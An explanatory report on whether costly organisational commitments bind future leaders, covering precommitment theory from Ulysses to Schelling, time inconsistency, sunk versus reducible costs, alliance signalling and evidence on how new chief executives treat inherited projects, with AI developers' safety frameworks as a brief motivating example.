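# Whether costly commitments by organisations can bind their future leaders

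## What it means for an organisation to bind its future leaders

An organisation's leaders sometimes promise in public to do something later that they or their successors may not want to do when the time comes. Suppose the directors of a company announce that they will halt a profitable project if it proves dangerous. Five years later, tests indicate that it is dangerous. Some of those directors have retired, and the rest have a payroll to meet, a competitor close behind and investors who bought in expecting the revenue. The company's current leaders have to decide whether to stop, and it is far from obvious how the old announcement will affect their decision.

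In this report, a pledge is a public promise about future conduct, whether or not anything enforces it. A commitment is an act or promise that makes a later course of action either impossible or more damaging to the person who would take it, so a pledge that can be broken without loss is not a commitment. A precommitment is a commitment made now to restrict a later choice. The successor is whoever makes the later decision, who may be the same leader under new circumstances.

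People who discuss costly promises tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether the leaders' willingness to pay shows that they mean what they promise. The second is whether anything they paid or signed will affect the choices of whoever is in charge in five years. The answer to one doesn't settle the other. A sincere founder can leave the next chief executive free to abandon the promise, while a cynical founder who signs an enforceable contract for publicity still binds their successor.

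Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made pledges much like the one in the example in their safety frameworks. These are published policies that specify the safeguards required for each dangerous capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, is one. The theory for judging such pledges is much older, and its standard example comes from Homer.

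### Ulysses and his crew

In book 12 of the *Odyssey*, Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' singing lures sailors to their deaths. On her advice, he has his crew stop their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. He orders them not to release him until the ship is past the island, and to tighten the ropes if he begs. Ulysses hears the song and the ship sails on. The economist Strotz (1955) used the line about tightening the ropes as the epigraph to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*.

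Tying Ulysses to the mast restrains him only if his crew obey his earlier order to keep him there over his later order to release him. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Spinoza answered this question for kings, in a passage that Elster (2000) quotes at length in a book also titled *Ulysses Unbound*. He argued that the fundamental laws count as the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse a command that contravenes them are obeying him. Kings even instruct their judges to refuse such commands. Since nothing physically restrains the king, the arrangement relies on officials who know which of his orders takes precedence. A company that wants to restrain its chief executive is mostly in the same position, because someone eventually has to refuse an instruction.

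Jon Elster did more than anyone to make Ulysses the emblem of precommitment, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). There he suggested that independent central banks and periodic elections could be read as devices by which a democracy binds itself, a view he later partly retracted. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the later book, Elster (2000) credits much of his change of mind to his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that people in politics only try to bind others. Elster finds the remark too sweeping, but now thinks it is closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-makers are chiefly restraining themselves. He points out that Ulysses, besides having himself tied up, had his rowers' ears plugged with wax.

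In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster uses an example from French history to argue against his own position. By his account, Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles in July 1789, while the constituent assembly was sitting there, and in September ordered a regiment in Flanders to march on Paris. In response, the assembly's constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing any regiment within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without the legislators' consent. The king had no part in making that clause, so nobody had bound himself.

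Elster's second example is hypothetical and closer to what happens in a boardroom. Suppose 51 per cent of a constituent assembly favours strong property rights and fears that its view will soon be a minority view in the country. It can use its majority to write those rights into the constitution and require a 67 per cent vote to remove them. This is entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision, and the people it restrains are the assembly's minority and future voters. Elster does accept some real cases of self-binding, such as the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90, which created a constitutional court with power to strike down parliament's own laws. But he says no electorate ever gave up the power to recall its representatives to guard against its own impulses, and that politicians' motives probably better explain why voters lack that power.

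He warns generally against treating a group as a large individual, and the warning applies to companies. A founder who means to retire in three years and signs a twenty-year promise gives up very little personally. Ulysses bound only himself, whereas a company's promise raises the question of whether its current leaders have the right to bind later ones. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, collects versions of this question about constitutions, including why a framework from two centuries ago should have such power over people living now. Shareholders and employees who arrive after the promise can ask much the same.

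A company is more like Ulysses than a nation is in one respect, though, because courts, regulators and business partners can hold it to its commitments. An individual can also bind himself through an institution he does not control, as when someone who inherits a fortune and doesn't trust himself with it buys a certificate that nobody will cash for a year. Elster observes that a society has almost no outside institutions that can bind it, apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund.

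### How losing an option can help

A leader can sometimes gain by giving up options, even though having more of them is usually better. Schelling (1956) explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining*. Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both facts, so he won't believe the buyer who insists on $16,000, since the buyer would obviously pay $19,000 rather than lose the house. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At $19,000 the house would cost him $24,000 in all, $4,000 more than it is worth to him. He will therefore walk away at any price above $16,000, and a seller who can see the bet has to take that price or keep the house.

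The buyer gets the outcome he wants by making himself worse off in every other outcome. As Schelling put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself.

In one of Schelling's variations, the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The agent wins the bargain because other people have limited what he may do. A successor can likewise benefit from a restriction that somebody else wrote. Limits like this can also help outside of bargaining. The essay *Precommitments* quotes a later line of Schelling's, that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Being open to lawsuits helps a borrower,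 because few people will lend to someone they could never take to court.

### Plans that fail without any surprise

Organisations would not need to bind their future leaders if leaders always carried out what had been planned. Economists have found two separate reasons why they may not, even when nothing unexpected happens. They call the problem time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to act on it.

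Strotz traced the problem to how people weigh the future. Suppose someone gives full weight to whatever happens today and half weight to anything later (the numbers are only for illustration). A tedious job will take 6 units of effort on Tuesday and bring a benefit of 10 on Wednesday. On Monday both lie in the future, so she weighs 3 units of effort against a benefit of 5 and resolves to do the job. On Tuesday the effort counts in full, so she weighs 6 against 5 and puts the job off until Wednesday, when the same thing happens again. She changes her mind even though she has learned nothing new and her tastes haven't changed. Strotz proved that a plan is safe from this kind of reversal only if the weight on an event *t* periods away has the form *k^t*, so that each period of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Under any other pattern of weights, he wrote, the person the next day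 is in effect "a different person with a new discount function".

Someone who foresees this can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Or she can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for abandoning the plan later. Strotz's examples of precommitment were Christmas savings clubs that paid poor returns and his own choice to draw his salary over twelve months when he could have drawn it over nine and earned interest.

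Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the problem arises even without any such quirk. In their example, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but if houses do go up there, the sensible course is to protect them with dams and levees. Builders expect this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees. Announcing that no levees will come doesn't deter the builders, because they can see that the government would be foolish to keep to this once families live there. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the Nobel Prize (2004) treats this as the paper's key insight and applies it to tax rates and monetary policy.

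Kydland and Prescott insist that the problem arises even when the officials who build the levees consider the entire future. Those officials have no reason to consider how their predictable leniency affected builders years earlier. For organisations, this result is more troubling than Strotz's. His planner fails because her weights shift, and a board might hope to avoid that by appointing steadier people. But a successor with exactly the founders' values and excellent judgement can still find, when the time comes, that breaking the promise is the best thing to do. The same paper's patent example is more encouraging. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, yet few people would take that policy seriously, because they consider how the rule as a whole affects inventors.

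Backward induction is the method for finding out whether a promise will survive. It means starting from the last decision, working out what the person making it will prefer, and reasoning back to the start. Suppose a town will license a chemical plant only if it expects the company to shut it after a leak. The plant earns £20 million before any leak, and £5 million more if it keeps running afterwards. After a leak, the manager would choose £5 million over nothing and keep the plant running. The town foresees this and refuses the licence, so the company also misses out on the £20 million. Now suppose the company deposits £8 million, which the town keeps if the plant runs after a leak. Keeping it running would then lose the company £3 million, so the manager would close it. The town foresees this too and grants the licence. The deposit works because it is larger than what the manager would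 gain by breaking the promise.

Real people often depart from backward induction. In experiments, players often look only a few steps ahead, and many turn down money when they think an offer is unfair. Backward induction is therefore best used to test how a promise would fare with a calculating successor, and is less reliable for predicting what a particular successor will do.

### What a commitment can change, and for whom

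A commitment can affect a later leader by changing her options, the payoffs of those options, or what other people believe and therefore do.

*Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of Elster's later book, catalogues devices that cover the first two. People remove options, attach penalties to them, or make them available only after a delay. They also shield themselves from knowing that an option exists, as the wax did for the rowers. A company that has sold the dangerous plant has removed an option, while one that has lodged a deposit can still take the option but would lose the money. The difference matters when the temptation grows. A gain of £5 million does not justify losing an £8 million deposit, but a gain of £50 million does. A plant that has been sold is unavailable at either figure, unless the new leader can buy it back.

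Outsiders' beliefs constrain future leaders less directly. If the builders had been certain that no levees would come, they would not have built houses on the flood plain, and later officials would not have had to choose whether to protect them. A promise that outsiders believe can therefore prevent the temptation to break it from arising. It can also make a breach more damaging, when customers or staff have come to the company because of the promise and would leave without it. But both effects depend on what outsiders expect of future leaders they may never have met, and outsiders can use backward induction to work out whether those leaders would keep the promise.

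How much any of this achieves depends on who the successor is. The easiest case is the same leader at a later date. She remembers why she made the promise, and her own name is on it. Her difficulty is either the one Strotz described or that circumstances are worse than she imagined. An heir chosen by the promise-makers probably shares their aims, but Kydland and Prescott's result is a reason not to rely on that too heavily. Strotz sketched a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the yearly income of an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. The brother in charge can set up an irrevocable trust. He can also give his favourites extra now, knowing that they will be out of favour later, which requires no cooperation from the next brother.

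The hardest leader to bind is a hostile replacement who arrives through a takeover or a boardroom revolt and intends to reverse course. She has no loyalty to the promise and may gain supporters by breaking it. Elster's 51 per cent were preparing for people like her. Appeals to the founders' intentions are unlikely to persuade her, so only the removal of options and the penalties that outsiders can impose are left to constrain her. Even these have limits, since, as Elster notes, a constitution can forbid its own amendment and still not prevent people from acting outside it. He quotes Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848 and thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy. Tocqueville wrote that the French should be treated like those lunatics whom it is unwise to tie up, in case the restraint enrages them.

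## Money already spent and the cost of breaking a promise

A company promises never to sell its customers' data and gives £50 million to charity to prove it is serious. The gift is a sunk cost, *S*, which no later choice can recover. A few years later, a new chief executive finds that the company could earn £10 million by selling the data. That gain is the temptation, *T*. Some customers would leave if it did, which would lose the company £6 million. That loss is the cost of breaking the promise, *R*.

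If she keeps the promise, the company is down by *S*, or £50 million. If she breaks it, the company ends up with *T* − *R* − *S*, which is 10 − 6 − 50, or a loss of £46 million. Breaking the promise is £4 million better, so she sells. Now suppose the departing customers would take £12 million with them instead of £6 million. Breaking the promise would then leave the company down £52 million, while keeping it would still leave the company down £50 million, so she doesn't sell. In general, she keeps the promise only if −*S* ≥ *T* − *R* − *S*. (If the two sides are equal, she is indifferent, and the formula assumes she keeps her word.) The gift, *S*, is on both sides and cancels, which leaves *R* ≥ *T*, so the size of the gift doesn't affect her decision.

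This describes a successor who considers only what she can still change. Some people stick to a plan because they have already spent money on it, but a founder can't assume that the next leader will do so. The successor also judges *T* and *R* by how they affect her. If her bonus depends on this year's revenue and the customers will leave after she retires, a £12 million loss to the company may matter very little to her.

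She may also expect to get away with it. If the probability that someone notices the breach is *p*, the expected cost of breaking the promise is *pR*, and the condition becomes *pR* ≥ *T*. With *R* at £12 million and an even chance of discovery, she expects to lose £6 million and gain £10 million, so she sells. To stop her, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 83 per cent, or the penalty at even odds would have to rise to £20 million. If the chance of discovery were one in ten, the penalty would have to be £100 million. These thresholds would be somewhat lower for a cautious executive and somewhat higher for a gambler.

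### Payments that do not cancel

The chemical company paid its £8 million deposit in advance, but the deposit still restrained its manager because the town would return the money if the plant closed after a leak. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) calls such a payment a reducible cost, meaning one that the sender has already paid but can offset later by keeping the promise. Suppose the charity in the data example agreed to return £15 million of the gift if the company kept its word. The company would then lose £35 million by keeping the promise and £46 million by breaking it, even with *R* at its original £6 million. The refundable part of an advance payment therefore belongs in *R*, and only the rest is sunk.

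Quek also separates sunk costs from instalment costs, which fall due later whether or not anyone tests the promise. His example is a nuclear base that the United States builds abroad to show that it will defend the host. Construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. If nothing can stop the instalments, they cancel out, as the charitable gift did. If a successor can stop them, the money she would save is one more reason to abandon the promise, and Quek points out that the sender then needs some further penalty to make it believable that the instalments will be paid.

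Spending can also bind a successor by changing what is worth doing later. Suppose the data company deletes its records and disbands the team that could have packaged them for sale, so that rebuilding would cost £30 million. Selling data would then lose the company £20 million even with *R* at zero, so the promise would hold. The successor's choice depends on the cost of rebuilding, which she would have to pay, and not on what the company has already spent on the dismantling. The protection weakens if rebuilding gets cheaper. If it cost £3 million, the temptation would rise to £7 million, and a £6 million penalty would no longer be enough to deter her.

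A specialised asset can give later leaders a financial reason to keep a commitment. If a shipyard builds a dock that fits only ferries, a later manager who stops working on ferries loses most of what the dock could have earned. The money spent on the dock is gone whatever she decides, but the dock's future earnings depend on her choice.

Economists have worked this out most fully for factories. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, studied an established firm that can invest before a possible rival decides whether to enter its market. In the model, as described in AUEB's lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, the established firm first installs capacity, the rival then decides whether to enter, and the firms in the market then choose how much to produce. The established firm can add capacity later but can't get rid of any.

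For example, suppose the market price is 100 minus the total number of units on sale. A unit of capacity costs 30 to install, making a unit of output costs another 10, and the rival has to pay 150 to set up. If the established firm has built nothing in advance, each firm will make 20 units, the price will be 60, and the rival will earn 400 before its set-up cost, so it enters. Now suppose the established firm has already installed 36 units of capacity. It can't recover the 30 it spent on each, so an extra unit of output costs it only 10, and it will use all its capacity even if the rival enters. The rival's most profitable choice would then be to make 12 units, but this would earn it only 144, less than the 150 set-up cost, so it stays out.

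Without the threat of entry, the established firm would have installed only 30 units, so it installed the extra six to keep the rival out. They are still worthwhile because the firm earns 864 alone in the market, compared with at most 450 if it lets the rival in.

Announcing an output of 36 without building the plant would not deter the rival. Each unit would then cost the established firm 40, so the firm would cut output to 20 once the rival arrived. Building capacity for more than 40 units would not strengthen the threat, because the rival can work out that the established firm would never produce more than 40 against it. If setting up cost the rival less than 100, no amount of capacity would keep it out.

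This is consistent with the rule that sunk costs cancel. The price of the plant cancels, but the firm still has the plant, which makes the threat cheaper to carry out. This works only because the firm can't get its money back. If it could sell spare capacity for the full 30, using a unit would cost it 40 again, and it would cut output as soon as the rival entered. A new chief executive who wants to maximise profit inherits the same plant and the same production costs, so she would also run it at 36, even if she thought building it had been a mistake.

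Whether an established firm would keep capacity idle to threaten a potential rival depends on how the two would compete if the rival entered. According to the AUEB notes, firms held idle plant in Michael Spence's earlier model, but Dixit ruled this out because a firm would not find it worthwhile to carry out the threat. But in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (2000), Allen, Deneckere and colleagues let the firms compete on price after choosing their capacities, and found that an established firm that has kept a rival out may hold idle capacity.

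The same notes describe a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton with a simple penalty for breach. In round figures, a buyer values a good at £100 and a seller can make it for £50. A rival may appear whose cost is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. The buyer signs a contract to pay the seller £75, or a £50 penalty if he buys elsewhere. He will break the contract only if the rival charges £25 or less, so the rival's cost must also be £25 or less. The penalty halves the chance of entry, from one in two to one in four, by keeping out rivals with costs between £25 and £50, who could have supplied the good more cheaply than the seller. A penalty prevents every breach worth less than the penalty, including some that would have left people better off overall.

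### Tying hands or sinking costs

A government that promises to defend an ally faces a severe version of the founder's problem, because someone else may have to choose between fighting and backing down, and fighting may be disastrous. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to make such a promise believable. Leaders can tie their hands by creating what he called audience costs, which are the penalties that voters and domestic rivals will impose if the leader doesn't follow through. This raises *R*. Leaders can also sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which they have to pay for at once, but this raises only *S*.

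Fearon built a game for each method. One of his two main results is that leaders don't bluff in either game, meaning that they never spend money or create a cost for retreating and then fail to respond when challenged. A resolute leader can spend more than a bluffer would find worthwhile, or can make retreat so humiliating that a bluffer wouldn't dare to copy her. She doesn't suffer the humiliation herself, because she doesn't intend to retreat.

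Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. They pay for mobilisation whether or not anyone challenges them, but they incur audience costs only if they back down. A leader who faces those costs will sometimes fight when she would otherwise have given way. Fearon admitted that his results left a puzzle, since the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the game doesn't seem to apply in every real crisis.

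Sunk costs in Fearon's sense can therefore show that a leader is resolute without making her more resolute. Slantchev (2005) wrote in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that they "cannot work as a commitment device". He objected that military spending is hardly ever a pure sunk cost. Armies mobilise mainly to win, and better odds of winning make fighting more attractive relative to surrender. Mobilisation therefore both sinks costs and ties the leader's hands.

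The algebra is close to that of the charitable gift. In Slantchev's model, a challenger who has spent *m* on mobilising compares the value of attacking, from which she subtracts *m*, with the value of backing down, from which she also subtracts *m*. The money cancels, but *m* also enters her chance of victory, and there it stays. Suppose a territory is worth 50 to her and a war would cost 30, apart from mobilisation. With forces equal to the defender's she has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 25 − 30, and she backs down if the defender stands firm. With three times the defender's forces her chance is three in four, war is worth 37.5 − 30, and she attacks. (These figures ignore the small advantage that his model gives to the side on the defensive.)

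When Slantchev combined both effects in one model, bluffing reappeared. In one of his numerical examples, the defender mobilises lightly, and the challenger can force him to give way by mobilising at a certain level. About 13 per cent of the challengers who do so would back down if he resisted, but he gives way because the other 87 per cent would fight and the challenger's forces have made war much worse for him. Slantchev observes that the challenger has in effect untied the defender's hands. A competitor's success can likewise undo a company's promise if it raises the temptation to break that promise above the penalty the founders set.

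Slantchev also found that firm commitments can backfire. A state that commits itself to fight avoids war only if fighting also becomes unpleasant enough for its opponent. If the state misjudges how much its opponent wants the territory, even a perfect commitment can make war almost certain.

### What wasted money reveals, and about whom

Money spent on nothing can still influence other people's choices. Game theorists call this burning money. Eric van Damme analysed it around 1990, as did Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel in separate work. Suppose Anna and Ben each run a firm, and the two firms need a common plug design. If both adopt Anna's design, she gains 9 and he gains 3, and the reverse if both adopt Ben's. If they choose different designs, neither gains anything.

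Before they choose, Anna publicly burns 4. If she then adopted Ben's design, she would get at most −1, whereas keeping her money would have guaranteed her at least 0. Ben concludes that she must intend to use her own design, so he adopts it too, and she finishes with 5. More strangely, Anna also gets her way if she burns nothing, merely because she could have burned the money. Ben can reason that she has passed up a likely 5, so she must be expecting 9, and he again adopts her design.

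This is forward induction, working out what someone intends from what she has already given up. Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* applies it to Dixit's factories, but lets firms avoid some fixed costs by closing down. The newcomer can then use a large plant to take over the market and drive the established firm out. To prevent this, the established firm typically has to build less capacity at the start, whereas Dixit's firm built more.

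Burning money works for Anna because she has no reason to abandon her design once Ben has adopted it. It can show which of two workable plans she has in mind, but it wouldn't make her keep to a plan that she later wanted to break. The company that promised not to sell data could burn any amount of money, and its chief executive would still sell the data because *T* (£10 million) is greater than *R* (£6 million).

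The inference is also hard to sustain after a change of leader. Suppose Anna burns the 4 and retires before either firm has chosen, and Carla takes over. Carla didn't burn anything, so Ben has learned nothing about her intentions. She would rather match Ben on either design than not match him. The two may still settle on Anna's plug out of habit, or because Ben has already bought the machinery to make it.

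The problem is more serious when a payment is supposed to show that someone is trustworthy. In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) models a government that pays a fee to join an institution and a penalty if it later cheats on its partners. Suppose cheating is worth 10 minus a penalty of 5, and honest cooperation is worth 7 to a reliable government and 3 to an unreliable one. Once inside, the reliable government cooperates, because 7 is more than 5, and the unreliable one cheats, because 5 is more than 3. An entry fee of 6 keeps the unreliable government out, because it would lose 1 by joining, while the reliable one would still gain 1. A fee below 5 would let the unreliable government in, and a fee above 7 would keep both out.

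If the reliable government pays its fee of 6, joins, and then loses an election to an unreliable one, the new government will cheat, because it gets −1 from cheating and −3 from cooperating. The fee was good evidence about the people who paid it, but they have left office. In Martin's model, a partner that would lose as much from being cheated as it would gain from cooperation needs a better than even chance that it is dealing with a reliable government. After the election, the partner has to estimate that chance from what it knows about the new government. The old payment is still some evidence about the new leaders if the founders chose successors like themselves, but almost none after a hostile takeover.

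Studies of treaties have found both effects. Martin cites Jana von Stein's work on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, which commits states that accept it to avoid certain currency practices. Von Stein concluded that the article only screens states, in that those that would find it easy to comply sign up and signing adds little further constraint. By contrast, Yoram Haftel's work on investment treaties, also cited by Martin, found that foreign investment responded only to treaties that both countries had ratified. This suggests that investors cared more about the legal obligation than the gesture of signing.

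### Nuclear weapons and paper promises

Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) put Fearon's distinction to a large historical test in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*. They asked whether a nuclear power protects an ally better by signing a treaty, which they treat as tying hands, or by stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's soil, which they treat as sinking costs. Their summary for general readers, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), explains that they used declassified documents and other records to identify all 23 publicly known deployments of nuclear weapons abroad between 1945 and 2000. They then compared how often other states attacked countries that hosted such weapons and countries that did not.

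Hosting the weapons made no detectable difference to a country's risk of attack. Many hosts were never attacked, but neither were many countries without the weapons, and Fuhrmann and Sechser call the gap between the two groups statistically negligible. Having a nuclear-armed ally, however, was associated with a much lower risk of attack, and such alliances deterred attacks far better than ordinary military alliances did.

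The result fits the condition *R* ≥ *T*, but it is not a clean test of it. Nuclear powers may have put their weapons in the places most likely to be attacked, which would hide any benefit, and 23 deployments are few enough for a modest effect to go undetected. Stationing weapons isn't a pure sunk cost either, since Quek estimates the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year. The treaties have the same problem von Stein found with Article VIII. A nuclear power may sign with countries it would have defended anyway, in which case the treaty would reflect its interests without changing what it later does. The study also measures whether attackers held back, which depends on what they expected the ally to do. It doesn't measure how often allies keep their promises. Martin, citing work by Brett Ashley Leeds, puts the rate at which they renege in wartime at about 25 per cent.

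Quek's own experiments provide somewhat more support for sunk costs as signals. He found that all four of his kinds of cost could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. But these experiments measured observers' impressions of a sender, and a sunk payment can improve those impressions without changing what the sender later chooses.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments mostly avoid tying their hands, however effective it may be. A leader with tied hands may be forced into what Reiter calls the wrong war, which since 1945 could mean a nuclear one. Leaders would rather sink costs, because spending makes a promise more believable and still leaves them free to stay out of a war.

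Reiter says that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough to let a signatory stay out of a war without violating the treaty, and he finds no clear violations once he allows for that wording. He also disputes the standard view that small garrisons abroad, such as the American troops in West Berlin, serve as tripwires whose deaths would force their government to fight. He denies that Truman, Eisenhower or Kennedy sent small contingents to Europe for that purpose. In his view, even the Soviet Perimeter system, often described as a doomsday machine, did not give a computer the power to start a nuclear war.

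This makes Fuhrmann and Sechser's result harder to interpret. If alliance treaties leave their signatories free to stay out of a war, it is less obvious that the treaties deter attackers by binding later leaders. They might still discourage desertion somewhat, since a government can comply with the letter of a treaty and lose its other allies' trust. Or attackers might simply learn from the treaties which countries the nuclear power already cares about. The published findings fit either explanation, but the treaty changes a later leader's decision only in the first.

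Reiter expects anyone making a promise to weigh credibility against flexibility, and inflexibility can do the most harm in war. He doesn't claim that leaders never tie their hands, or that people who write constitutions share their reluctance to do so. Company directors usually risk much less than wartime leaders, so they may be more willing to accept a real penalty for breaking a promise. But they have the same reason to prefer an expensive gesture, which can win them trust today without adding to the penalty their successors would face for going back on the promise.

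## Do successors honour what their predecessors spent?

A calculating successor ignores past spending that doesn't increase the penalty for breaking a promise. But many people hate to see money wasted, and planners sometimes count on that. Arkes and Blumer, in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted new power stations under construction before the industry's opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licences, the executive said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" and nobody in their right mind would stop the work.

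Part of this confidence has an economic basis, since finishing a half-built power station costs less than building one from scratch. The rest depends on the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to persist with something because of what they have already spent on it. Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for cases where people put more money into a failing course of action for this reason.

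The effect would change the rule that sunk costs cancel. Suppose that wasting a pound of the earlier spending troubles a successor as much as losing *w* pounds now. She will then keep the promise if *R* + *wS* ≥ *T*. In the data company's case, the gift (*S*) is £50 million, the temptation (*T*) is £10 million and breaking the promise costs £6 million (*R*). She sells if *w* is zero, but keeps the promise if she minds each wasted pound at least as much as losing eight pence (*w* ≥ 0.08). A very large gift could therefore influence a successor who only slightly dislikes waste, provided that she dislikes wasting money somebody else spent.

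### Using a dislike of waste to bind oneself

According to Hong (2018), the philosopher Robert Nozick was the first to suggest, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), that the sunk-cost effect can help people resist temptation. Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a concert the next day but suspects that she will feel like staying at home when the time comes. She knows that she hates wasting money, so she buys a ticket in advance.

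Suppose someone has bought a £40 ticket for Saturday, but when the day comes she would pay £10 to stay at home. If wasting a pound feels to her like losing 30 pence, wasting the ticket would feel like losing £12, so she goes. A friend who knows this about her can rely on her to turn up.

Steele (1996) replied to Nozick by defending the economists' doctrine that people should weigh only the costs they can still avoid. The concert example is compatible with this doctrine because the concertgoer's annoyance at the waste is still to come, and she can avoid it by going. Nozick's proposal requires only that she know she dislikes waste, even if the dislike is irrational.

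That condition is hard to meet on someone else's behalf. The ticket buyer knows how she reacts to waste, and on Friday she wants to feel that pressure on Saturday. Founders have to guess how a future chief executive will react. If she doesn't share their aim, she can treat her dislike of waste as a weakness and try to overcome it. The directors may even have appointed her because she is good at cutting losses. Nozick's device therefore suits a leader who expects to be in charge when the temptation comes, and perhaps one who knows her successor very well.

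### Saving a sacrifice from being in vain

In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), Thomas Kelly argues that nobody can undo a past event, but later actions can affect whether it achieved anything. This applies directly to other people's sacrifices. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes, Kelly says that someone who acts to prevent other people's past efforts from having been in vain redeems those efforts. He thinks wanting to do so can be reasonable.

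Suppose the data company's founders turned down lucrative offers for ten years. If the next chief executive keeps the promise, the founders may turn out to have spent those years building an unusually trustworthy company. If she sells the data, they will have given up the money for very little. She may care about that while understanding that she can't recover the money.

Kelly's reason applies only if keeping the promise would redeem the sacrifice. The philosopher Brian Weatherson, in *Sunk Costs* (2004), gives the example of the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. Playing him more could not redeem the salary, because only good baseball could do that and he was not going to play well. Likewise, a chief executive who thinks the founders' promise was pointless from the start will not think that keeping it can redeem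 their sacrifice.

Even a successor who wants to redeem a predecessor's sacrifice has some choice about how to do it. Kelly cites Gilbert Harman's observation that people often carefully choose new goals so that their past efforts will have served some purpose. The chief executive could sell the data, give some of the proceeds to the founders' favourite charity, and tell herself that she was continuing their work.

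Redeeming a sacrifice can also require new sacrifices from other people. In *Proportionality and Time*, McMahan considers whether a war must stop once it has caused as much harm as its aim could justify. He argues that the decision should depend on the harm still to come and that people should generally ignore past losses. But he allows a possible exception for losses that victory could partly redeem. A chief executive who forgoes £4 million to honour the founders is spending shareholders' money, so she has to consider whether her reason is also a good one for them.

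### Ordinary reasons to care about past spending

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) give more practical reasons for reacting to sunk costs. They argue that past spending can provide information, affect reputations, and leave people with too little money or time to do something else.

Baliga and Ely's *Mnemonomics* (2011) argues that people who no longer remember why they started a project may still know what it cost, and can use the cost as a clue to how valuable the project seemed. A successor is often in this position. If she finds a record of the £50 million gift but not of the reasoning behind it, she can infer that the founders expected their promise to be worth at least that much. The inference is stronger if she respects their judgement. It is of little use if she has their original forecasts, or if the market has changed completely since.

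Shortages of money and time can also lead a successor to keep a promise. If the gift emptied the company's reserves, the new chief executive may be unable to pay for the software she needs to package the data. If she retires in two years, she may not have time to build the business. These shortages change what she can do or expects to gain, so they would affect even someone indifferent to waste. They disappear if she finds a lender, or a buyer who already has the software.

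### What new executives do with inherited projects

Leaders seem to care less about their predecessors' spending than about their own. Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firms Investment Decisions*, found that after a change of management, companies became more likely to sell a recently acquired division at a loss, or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable. This doesn't seem to be because boards were replacing chief executives in order to get rid of their bad purchases, since the probability of such a sale rose by about the same amount after an apparent retirement at 65 as after a resignation.

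Banks offer another test, because an executive who approved a loan may be slow to admit that the borrower won't repay it. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed banks over time to see whether a change of senior managers affected how the banks recognised and wrote off problem loans. According to McNamara (2002), they concluded that such a change reduced the banks' commitment to those loans.

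Sarkar, in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, examined Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age, so the banks' performance could not have caused the change. The new chief executives reduced lending and set aside more money for future bad loans. This doesn't prove that they were indifferent to waste, because a new chief executive has a good reason to declare losses early, while people will still blame her predecessor.

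Other industries show a similar pattern. *The Vicious Cycle of CEO Pet Projects*, in strategy+business, describes a study of 5,420 chief executives at 2,991 American companies between 1980 and 2009. Annual investment rates were 6 to 8 percentage points lower in a chief executive's first three years, as the new team withdrew from old projects, than later in the term.

All of these results could also be explained by new leaders, who may have different information or beliefs about what they inherit. Guenzel's *In Too Deep* isolates the effect of the money spent by studying takeovers in which the buyer had agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose before the deal was complete, those shares became more valuable, and the buyer paid more for the same business through bad luck.

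The median acquisition cost $99 million. The middle half of the market movements spanned 8.5 percentage points, or roughly $8 million on the median deal. A cost increase of that size lowered by 8 to 9 per cent the rate at which companies later sold the acquired business. Market movements that did not affect the price, such as those after the deal was complete, did not predict sales.

The effect was 30 to 50 per cent smaller after the chief executive who had made the acquisition stepped down. Guenzel takes this as evidence that executives respond mainly to costs they incurred themselves. But at least half of the effect remained under their successors. New chief executives may dislike wasting their predecessors' money, or they may be humouring directors who approved the deal and are still on the board. Guenzel acknowledges that executives might defer to other people's sunk-cost thinking to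 protect their careers, although he found no evidence that younger executives, who have more of a career to protect, accounted for the results.

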